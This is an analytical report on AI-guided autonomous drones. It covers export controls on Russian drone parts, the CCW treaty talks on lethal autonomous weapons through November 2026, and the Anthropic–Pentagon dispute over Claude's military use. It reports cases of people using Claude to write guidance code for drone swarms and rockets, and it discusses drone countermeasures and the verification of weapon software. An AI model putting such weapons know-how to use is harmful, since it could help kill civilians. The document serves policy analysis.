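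Over that much time, an opposing army could build defences. Jamming would not stop a drone that needs no signal, but Ukrainian troops already train with an American interceptor drone that uses AI. Cheap measures may also work. In Anthropic's simulations, none of the models could reliably hit vehicles that were camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around them. Soldiers can use such measures much more easily than civilians, so a government that attacked an unarmed population under its control would face far weaker defences.

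Supporters of these weapons reply that greater precision reduces deaths. That may be true if the attacker wants to spare civilians, but precision also makes it easier to kill them deliberately. With a hit rate of 15 percent instead of 75, killing a million people would take over 13 million drones.

The argument is therefore much stronger for governments than for terrorists. Governments can already kill on this scale with artillery, bombs or starvation, so the main new danger is that a leader might need fewer people to cooperate.

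### Fewer errors or less restraint

The argument that AI guidance reduces errors is based mainly on hit rates. A drone that hits the vehicle its operator chose will not crash into a nearby house, and an army that needs fewer drones per target will cause fewer stray explosions. But a strike counts as a hit even if the operator chose the wrong vehicle. To test whether AI guidance reduces harm to civilians, researchers would have to compare civilian deaths per strike with and without it, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

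The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* rejects the claim, arguing that the most technologically advanced conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" and no better outcomes for civilians. It gives no casualty figures, and much of that devastation may have come from bombs, artillery or deliberate attacks on civilians. Still, these conflicts show that an army with precise weapons does not necessarily use them to protect civilians.

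The opposite worry is that autonomy weakens restraint. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that the pressure to use more autonomous drones will push aside human decisions about proportionate force and the protection of civilians. Ukraine requires a human in the loop for combat decisions, but Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told Reuters that AI could eventually become so fast that human involvement would slow decisions. An army that expected its enemy to stop waiting for human approval would be under strong pressure to do the same.

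Unlawful attacks would also become harder to investigate, and commanders who expect no investigation have less reason to be careful. According to Small Wars Journal, a drone with little or no data link may leave no video or operator log, so investigators may be unable to establish what it detected or who was responsible.

The removal of the V2U's modem is evidence that military pressure can lead armed forces to give up human control within months, but it doesn't show that civilian deaths rose as a result. The May 2025 incident is a warning about what such drones might do, but a single reported attack cannot show whether they make more mistakes than pilots, who also hit civilians, sometimes on purpose.

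### What export controls did to Russian production

Western governments tightened controls on exports of chips and other electronics to Russia after the full-scale invasion of 2022. To see which parts still reached Russian drones, Bondar used a database in which Ukrainian military intelligence records components from captured and crashed weapons. By January 2026, the database listed 705 drone components that could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors.

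| | Processors | Memory | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share from companies based in the United States | 57% | 69% | 38% |

Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of the 705 components, but China is the main route by which restricted parts reach Russia. Direct exports from Western countries fell sharply after 2022, while shipments from China and Hong Kong rose. Most of the parts are commercial electronics also used in civilian products, so a manufacturer may not know where they end up.

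The controls did not cut off Russia's supply. But the database lists the parts investigators identified, so it does not show how many Russia imported or what it paid. Some of the parts may have left their country of origin before 2022. Nobody seems to have measured how many more drones Russia would have built without the controls.

Russian drone production grew despite the controls. In April 2025 President Vladimir Putin said that the country had made 1.5 million drones in the past year and needed many more, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. The controls probably influenced which drones Russia builds. The Molniya's designers chose simple materials and common civilian parts partly to reduce the effect of sanctions. Kronshtadt, which makes large, complex drones, was reportedly heading for bankruptcy by August 2025. Bondar lists sanctions among the company's problems, along with debt,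 the loss of an investor and reliance on state contracts.

Controls on advanced chips appear to restrict Russia more in training large models than in building AI-guided drones. Russia acknowledges in its national AI strategy that it has limited access to advanced computing, and it mostly adapts models developed in other countries. Training a frontier model requires thousands of powerful chips, while a drone needs one small computer, which is much easier to smuggle.

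### How the technology reaches armed groups

*How drones are reshaping modern warfare around the globe* (Kakissis, Akinwotu and Peralta, 2026) reports that drones have already spread well beyond national armies, including to criminal networks. AI guidance could make drones more useful to small groups by reducing the skill needed to operate them. Euromaidan Press reports that operators can learn to use some of the new Ukrainian drones in 30 minutes.

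Anthropic's September report on misuse describes six cases of people using Claude to write software for conventional weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Freelancers in Russia were working on a swarm of autonomous attack drones. In northern Yemen, a cell used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance code for rockets and missiles. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

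These cases show that people outside established weapons companies are trying to use large models in this way, but not that an armed group has used a drone that chooses its own targets. The ICRC expects armed groups and criminal organisations to obtain autonomous weapons eventually, as they have obtained other kinds of weapons.

Governments may also pass the technology on. Iran supplied Russia with its Shahed attack drones and helped it build a factory for them, and Russian engineers later added better navigation and, in some cases, AI targeting. Bondar cites reports from 2026 that Iran has used Russian-made versions against the United Arab Emirates. Iran has supplied weapons to groups across the Middle East for decades, so those groups could get improvements made for the war in Ukraine without training a model or writing guidance code themselves.

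Anthropic has added classifiers to block weapons work on Claude. These may delay a group that depends on Claude's help, but the group could use an open-weight model or copy working software instead. Either way, Anthropic expects access to materials and manufacturing to remain an important constraint for now.

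## Treaty talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty specifically bans drones that choose their own targets. Governments began discussing such a treaty in 2013, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to draft a text, without deciding whether it would be binding.

### Thirteen years under the consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. Members can add protocols on particular weapons, and have adopted five. The latest dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants binding rules.

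In November 2013 members agreed to hold a first meeting on autonomous weapons, which took place the following May. After three years of informal discussions they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met since 2017. In 2019 they endorsed eleven nonbinding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. Since 2024 the group has worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revises as governments comment.

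CCW members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. They also need consensus on agendas and procedure, which gives an opponent many chances to use up meeting time. One advantage of the rule is that any protocol adopted under it would have the consent of the United States, Russia and China, which a treaty made elsewhere might not.

### What the draft would prohibit and restrict

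The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts if a person specified the type of target in advance. The definition would cover Russia's V2U drone if, as investigators believe, it selects its own targets, but not the far more numerous drones in Ukraine that follow a target their operator has chosen.

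The draft has two parts. The first would prohibit weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, the law of war, for example because they are inherently indiscriminate. States also could not make, stockpile or transfer such weapons, except for a few for training and developing countermeasures. The second would prohibit using a system whose effects its users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

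All other autonomous weapons would remain legal but would need "context-appropriate human judgement and control". How much control is appropriate would depend on the situation. For example, a ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles at sea might need less supervision than a drone searching a city. States would be advised, but not required, to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and to make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself.

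The prohibition would probably rule out few weapons, because almost every weapon has some lawful use. An army could lawfully send a swarm of drones against enemy soldiers in a desert with no civilians, so the draft would probably let it own the swarm, even though the same drones could massacre a town. A November 2024 version also prohibited using systems that operate without appropriate human control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control. It also objected that the new draft had dropped a requirement for predictable and explainable effects. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people, which the draft does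 not do.

The limit on the number of attacks is the measure most relevant to mass killing, but it doesn't clearly limit the number of weapons. A government could launch 100,000 drones and set each to attack once. A cap on how many drones one commander may launch would more directly address Stuart Russell's fear that one person could direct an enormous attack.

Delegations disagree even about the phrase "human control". At the group's session in March 2026, the American delegation rejected it and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, which is published by a women's peace organisation that campaigns for a ban. An officer who launched a drone with no communication link might easily meet the American standard, because good faith depends on what the officer honestly believed. The same officer might have much more trouble meeting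 a standard of human control, which depends on what the officer could limit or stop.

### The November 2026 outcome

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed that members negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Most states at the conference supported the idea, but Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Its objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

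*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened on Friday night. Supporters first gave up the commitment to a protocol and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m., the text still called on members to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

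The final decision gives the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus. According to the legal news site Jurist, members will decide only after drafting it whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The change of verb may matter less than the campaigners suggest, since a mandate to "negotiate" by consensus would also have let any member veto the result. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious, because the group could now fulfil its mandate with a text that only restates existing law. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the mandate a "significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). CCW members have at least agreed for the first time to draft an instrument on these weapons, and not just elements of one.

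### Where governments stand

The United States prefers voluntary norms and would largely leave controls to each government. Russia argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that any discussion must take account of states' defence interests. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*, diplomats at the talks accused Russia of filibustering but said the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept.

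The same summary lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. But in a 2022 working paper, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons very narrowly. To qualify, a weapon must, among other things, be impossible to stop once launched and able to evolve beyond human expectations. Few if any existing weapons fit that description, so China could accept a ban on such weapons without giving up its drones.

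European governments are divided, and accounts of their positions conflict. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) reports that France, Germany and Italy were among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October, and that Britain did not join them. However, the outlet's later summary lists France, Germany and Britain among the states that resisted a binding law. France and Germany may have wanted negotiations but preferred a weaker agreement. Ukraine, which depends on drones more than almost any other country, was reportedly open to a new protocol.

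Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Ireland, Austria, Belgium and New Zealand did the most to promote a binding protocol. They wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a finished draft that year.

On 29 October, 163 countries in a committee of the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution calling on the CCW to begin negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be binding. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine countries abstained. Many of the countries that could vote on the resolution are not CCW members.

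The other figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count that campaigners made halfway through the November conference. It is the better measure of support for a treaty because it concerns a binding instrument. But Jurist describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one, a looser standard than the title suggests. Neither figure shows how many governments would ratify a treaty that restricted weapons they wanted.

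### Whether existing law is enough

Armies must already distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take precautions before an attack. The American and Russian argument is correct to this extent, because these rules apply to every weapon and a commander who sends autonomous drones to kill civilians already commits a war crime.

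Supporters of new law reply that existing rules place duties on people and states, not on machines, which leaves a gap when nobody intended the harm. If a drone's software mistakes a bus for a military truck, the commander who launched it in good faith may not be guilty of a crime. The same is true when an ordinary missile malfunctions, and in both cases the state can still be responsible. But the gap would probably grow if armies left many more decisions to software that no officer could fully predict.

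The accountability gap hardly matters for deliberate mass killing, because the intent to kill civilians makes the attack a crime. A new treaty could help by banning making, owning or selling a weapon before anyone used it, as the Biological Weapons Convention does for biological weapons. Existing law mostly leaves states to judge the legality of the weapons they want. Many governments have a duty to review new weapons, but they seldom publish the reviews.

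Others reasonably worry that a vague requirement for human control could outlaw useful defences. Some ships and air-defence batteries already fire automatically at incoming missiles because a person would react too slowly. The December draft would allow these systems, since it permits weapons that attack military objects within a defined area. Its flexible wording on control was partly intended to address such concerns.

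At the March session, Pakistan argued that governments should ask whether the proposed safeguards meet present needs, not whether the words already appear in older treaties. That seems right, because if existing law required the same safeguards, the United States and Russia would give up very little by writing them into a protocol. Their resistance suggests that they expect a protocol to restrict something they want to do.

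### Blinding lasers and landmines

In October 1995, CCW members adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had widely used them. China had offered such a laser for export that year, and the United States had been developing them but cancelled a portable model. The three largest military powers later joined the protocol, and no army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since.

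The ban on blinding lasers was easy to accept because the weapons offered little that a rifle did not, and the protocol still allowed range-finders and other useful lasers. Their absence from later wars is therefore weak evidence that the protocol restrained anyone. The same is true of the Biological Weapons Convention, since many states never wanted germ weapons.

Landmines were already in use around the world when governments tried to ban them. CCW members could agree only to restrict antipersonnel mines in 1996, so Canada invited willing governments that October to write a ban outside the convention. In December 1997, 122 states signed the resulting treaty in Ottawa. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

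The treaty had considerable effects without them. Members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade nearly ended. *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly count by campaigners that includes other explosives left behind by war, recorded over 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. Mine clearance and the end of several wars also contributed to this decline. By 2023 the number had risen above 5,700, and Myanmar and Syria, which had not joined the treaty, had the most casualties. The United States has hardly used antipersonnel mines since 1991, although it supplied them to Ukraine in 2024.

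In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they were leaving the mine ban treaty. They had given up mines when they felt safe, but wanted them back once they feared an attack by Russia, which borders all five and is outside the treaty. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, mentions these withdrawals as part of the difficult background to the Geneva talks.

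| | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Antipersonnel mines, 1997 | Autonomous weapons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use when talks took place | Almost none | Widespread | Limited, but growing |
| Military value | Low | Moderate | High |
| What makes the weapon illegal, or might | Its design and purpose | Its design | Mostly its software |
| United States, Russia and China | All joined | None joined | Two oppose binding rules; China is reportedly open to them |

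Like blinding lasers, autonomous weapons are not yet in wide use by armies. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared only in select instances. But the military value of autonomous weapons is closer to that of mines, or well above it, because a drone that needs no radio link can keep operating when radio signals are jammed. A ban would therefore require armies to give up much more than the laser ban did, and a country next to Russia would have at least as much reason to leave it as the five countries had to leave the landmine treaty.

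### How anyone could check a limit on software

Inspectors can count mines, but they could not tell by looking at a drone whether it chooses its own targets. The same camera and computer can follow a target an operator has marked or search for one without an operator, and the only difference may be a software update. An army could show inspectors the permitted software and install the other version afterwards. It would also be reluctant to reveal its code, because the code would help an enemy deceive or evade the drone.

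Under the December draft, states would test and review their own weapons, exchange information about these reviews voluntarily, and investigate incidents themselves. The draft does not provide for international inspections, so a government that planned to break the rules would face no outside check until someone found evidence on a battlefield.

Captured V2U drones have provided such evidence. But wreckage isn't always conclusive, because a drone with a radio link may still have chosen its target without an operator.

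In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way for a government to prove that a person had approved an attack. The weapon system would record what the operator saw and decided, compute a short digital fingerprint of the record, and send the fingerprint to an international body. The record would stay secret. If somebody later accused the government of an unlawful attack, the government could release the record, and the body could check it against the fingerprint to see whether anyone had altered it.

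This would let an honest government defend itself, but a dishonest one could fail to record some attacks or have an operator approve hundreds of targets without looking at them. It would also provide evidence only after people had died. Limits meant to prevent mass killing would be easier to check if they applied to physical things, such as the number of launchers that can release hundreds of drones at once or the explosive power of small drones. Even these limits would be hard to agree on while Ukraine and Russia use drones by the million.

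### Diplomacy and deployment

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, warned in March that technology would overtake the talks if governments waited. The timing of recent changes supports his warning.

| | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Russia removes the communication equipment from V2U drones | About 4 months |
| Landmine treaty, from Canada's invitation to signature | 14 months |
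| Blinding-laser protocol, from adoption to entry into force | 33 months |
| CCW talks on autonomous weapons, to the end of the new mandate | 15 years |

If members adopted a binding protocol at the end of 2028 and it took as long as the laser protocol to enter into force, it would take effect in the second half of 2031. The CCW also devotes little time to the subject. Schialer's plan set aside 15 days a year for negotiations, and in 2025 the members' annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

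The landmine treaty shows that diplomacy can move much faster when governments opposed to a ban do not take part in the talks. Slower progress in frontier AI would give negotiators little extra time, because these drones don't depend on frontier AI.

### A treaty without the major military powers

In den Bosch also thought that some countries might pursue a separate treaty if the CCW failed to agree. After November's result, Løvold wants them to do so. They could copy the landmine process or use the UN General Assembly, where a majority can overrule objectors. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on an arms trade treaty in 2013, its supporters took it to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week. But the 163 countries that voted for October's resolution endorsed negotiations inside the CCW, and some might not join talks outside it.

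Such a treaty would have the least effect on the governments most able to kill with drones on a catastrophic scale. Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly stay out. South Korea and Turkey, which also make advanced weapons, reportedly resisted binding rules at the Geneva talks. China is Russia's main source of restricted electronics, so a ban on supplying parts would not cover that source unless China joined.

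A treaty could do more to keep autonomous weapons from spreading further. Members could make it a crime for companies and individuals on their territory to build or sell autonomous weapons that target people. Existing law often doesn't apply until somebody uses such a weapon. Armed groups would then have fewer suppliers, though they could still adapt civilian drones or get weapons from a government outside the treaty. The United States might also find it harder to use these weapons in operations with allies that had banned them.

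## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons

Without a treaty, the U.S. Defense Department sets the main limits on its own autonomous weapons. In 2026 Anthropic, one of its suppliers, insisted on an additional limit, and the department cancelled the company's contracts.

### What US policy allows

The department, which also calls itself the Department of War, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive does not ban them. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

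What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. Nobody has to steer the weapon or approve each target, as long as people decide how, when, where and why to use it and take care to follow the law of war. An officer who sent a drone into a defined area to find and destroy tanks could meet this standard without seeing any of the tanks.

Testers must check that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it stays within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or ask an operator. Senior officials must generally also review and approve weapons that choose their own targets, once before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review for "urgent military need", but the department must tell Congress. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development,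 fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists some exemptions, mostly for defensive systems, such as supervised weapons that intercept attacks on a base.

The directive covers only weapon systems, so software that recommends targets to an officer may fall outside it, even if the officer approves nearly every recommendation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a broader definition that would treat the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

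On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a rapid revision could shorten testing or make it harder for commanders to exercise judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text appears to be public. A June bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would write some protections into law, including a way for operators to deactivate a system that behaves illegally or in unintended ways. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee approved the rules but that the House version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion.

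### The terms Anthropic refused

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance with those limits in place.

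In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. American policy permits autonomous weapons, so the department's wording would have let it use Claude to run one.

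Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that some uses were beyond what "today's technology can safely and reliably do".

### The government's response and the lawsuits

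On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the military and some other agencies up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and on 3 March he signed the formal designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. According to Invezz's *Anthropic to challenge Pentagon supply-chain risk designation in court* (2026), the government had previously used the label against companies tied to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic was the first American company to receive it.

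Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The rulings conflict in tone, but they concern different designations.

| | Defence procurement law, section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two judges to one, 25 September 2026 |
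| Main reason | The government was retaliating for criticism and had no sound basis for fearing sabotage | The department had "ample support" for finding a security risk |

The San Francisco judge also found the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors unlawful. But Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the second ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

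CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticizes the ruling for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. A supplier that wants to keep some control over its product now has reason to worry about being designated a supply chain risk, as well as about losing a contract.

### What other companies accepted

OpenAI made a new agreement with the department after Anthropic's refusal, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Under the part of the text that OpenAI published, the department may use its AI for all lawful purposes, but the AI will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, a looser standard than control, so this clause may exclude little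 that the department wanted to do.

OpenAI also said it would supply its models only through the cloud. That would keep them off a drone's onboard computer, though a model in the cloud could still send instructions to a drone with a working data link. Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, but OpenAI was a competitor that had just won the work Anthropic lost.

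In April, Google reportedly accepted a contract stating that the military should not use Google's AI for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but the contract reportedly gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly agreed to all lawful uses in classified systems. None of these contracts is public in full, so they are hard to compare closely, but no other large supplier is known to have kept a flat prohibition like Anthropic's.

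### Whether the models were reliable enough

In emails to the department, Amodei justified the restriction by citing Claude's behavior, including its "edge cases, and failure modes". Language models can act in ways their developers did not intend, which is more dangerous when they have little supervision.

Even a small error rate can make an autonomous weapon very dangerous when most of the vehicles it examines are civilian. In a hypothetical example, a system examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. It recognises 99 percent of the military vehicles and mistakes 1 percent of the civilian ones for military. It would select 99 military vehicles and 99 civilian ones, so half of its attacks would be mistakes. A commander could reduce the errors by choosing an area with few civilians.

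Nobody appears to have published a test of how well Claude chooses targets. Anthropic's drone simulations tested only Claude's guidance code. Still, the government did little to contest the company's judgment. Hegseth called its concerns "understandable" at the February meeting, and the government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

Two of the appeals judges made a similar point against Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying at the May hearing that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". That could be a reason for the department to avoid Claude, but it is at least as good a reason to keep any such model, including those from the suppliers that replaced Anthropic, from deciding whom to kill.

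Gulf Times' *Anthropic has strong case against Pentagon blacklisting* reports that Anthropic opposed domestic surveillance on principle but opposed autonomous weapons because AI was not yet reliable enough. The second objection would no longer apply once models became reliable enough. Until then, if the department applied its directive strictly, a model that was too unreliable would fail the required tests. Anthropic's restriction would then matter only if officials waived the review, weakened the tests or treated the model as something other than part of a weapon.

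The argument about reliability mainly concerns accidents, since a more precise weapon would also help a government that wants to kill civilians. Amodei addressed that danger separately in a January essay, which called for firm limits to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

### Who should decide

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The accusation has a serious argument behind it. Voters can't remove a company's managers as they can a government. And if each supplier imposed different limits, an army might discover mid-battle that it could not use a system it depended on.

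The department's evidence that Anthropic sought such a role is weak. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the company had asked to approve operational decisions. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said officials would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its prohibitions. Such calls would have been unworkable during a missile attack, but they concerned exceptions to two prohibited uses. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

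Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. In the San Francisco case, the government did not challenge Anthropic's evidence that it could not do so. Once the department or its contractors have installed a model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The government's other conduct also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement, and in April officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

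The government's strongest argument is that it may choose a supplier whose terms it likes, and the San Francisco judge accepted this. But that doesn't mean the government may punish a company for refusing its terms and criticising it in public.

Leaving the decision to elected officials also protects people only as far as the law does. The executive branch wrote Directive 3000.09 and can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, so even if the government promises to use AI lawfully, it keeps a good deal of control over the limits. An act of Congress would address the complaint about unelected executives better than a contract clause could, and it would bind every supplier.

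### What the refusal changed

The military continued to use Claude after Anthropic's refusal. Two sources cited by Carrier Management (2026) said that US forces were using it for operations in Iran when the designation came. Anthropic had not objected to those operations. The government's decision to remove Claude from all the department's systems therefore affected far more military work than Anthropic's two prohibitions did.

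There is also no public evidence that the department had a weapon whose deployment depended on Claude. An American drone manufacturer could use small, freely available software, as the makers of Russia's V2U reportedly did. A large model might matter more for coordinating many drones or choosing targets from intelligence reports, but the department could use models from OpenAI or Google for those tasks, or run an open-weight model itself.

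Even when the department wanted to use Claude, the prohibition was only a term in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the military used the model. The prohibition might have deterred officials who worried about breaking a contract, but it would have done little to stop a government intent on mass killing.

If a substitute exists, the delay from a refusal is roughly

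date when the next willing supplier is ready − date when the refusing supplier would have been ready

and it is zero if the substitute is ready first. Leading American companies are often only months apart, so a refusal by one of them would probably gain months at most. A joint refusal could do more, but it is unlikely. If four suppliers were each equally likely to refuse or accept, and decided independently, all four would refuse about 6 percent of the time.

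The companies' decisions affect one another. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, which suggests that one company's refusal can strengthen objections inside others. The penalties, however, discourage companies from refusing. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. NSPM-11 also directs officials to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to its policy, and Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that waivers can last no more than a year.

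The wider American programme has continued. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of October 2027 for the command's initial capability. Nothing in these plans suggests that Anthropic's refusal slowed military demand for autonomy. However, they don't prove that the department has found another model for the use Anthropic refused, because many of the command's drones may have human pilots.

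To find out whether the refusal delayed anything, investigators would need to know which weapons projects had planned, before February 2026, to use Claude, when their schedules changed and whether the replacement model passed the same tests. The refusal removed a capability, at least for a while, if a project stopped and no other model could do the work, but not if the project continued on schedule with OpenAI's model. Congress will receive a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and the Pentagon must also report waivers. Those reports could reveal a delay, but only if they identify the AI models involved. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons.
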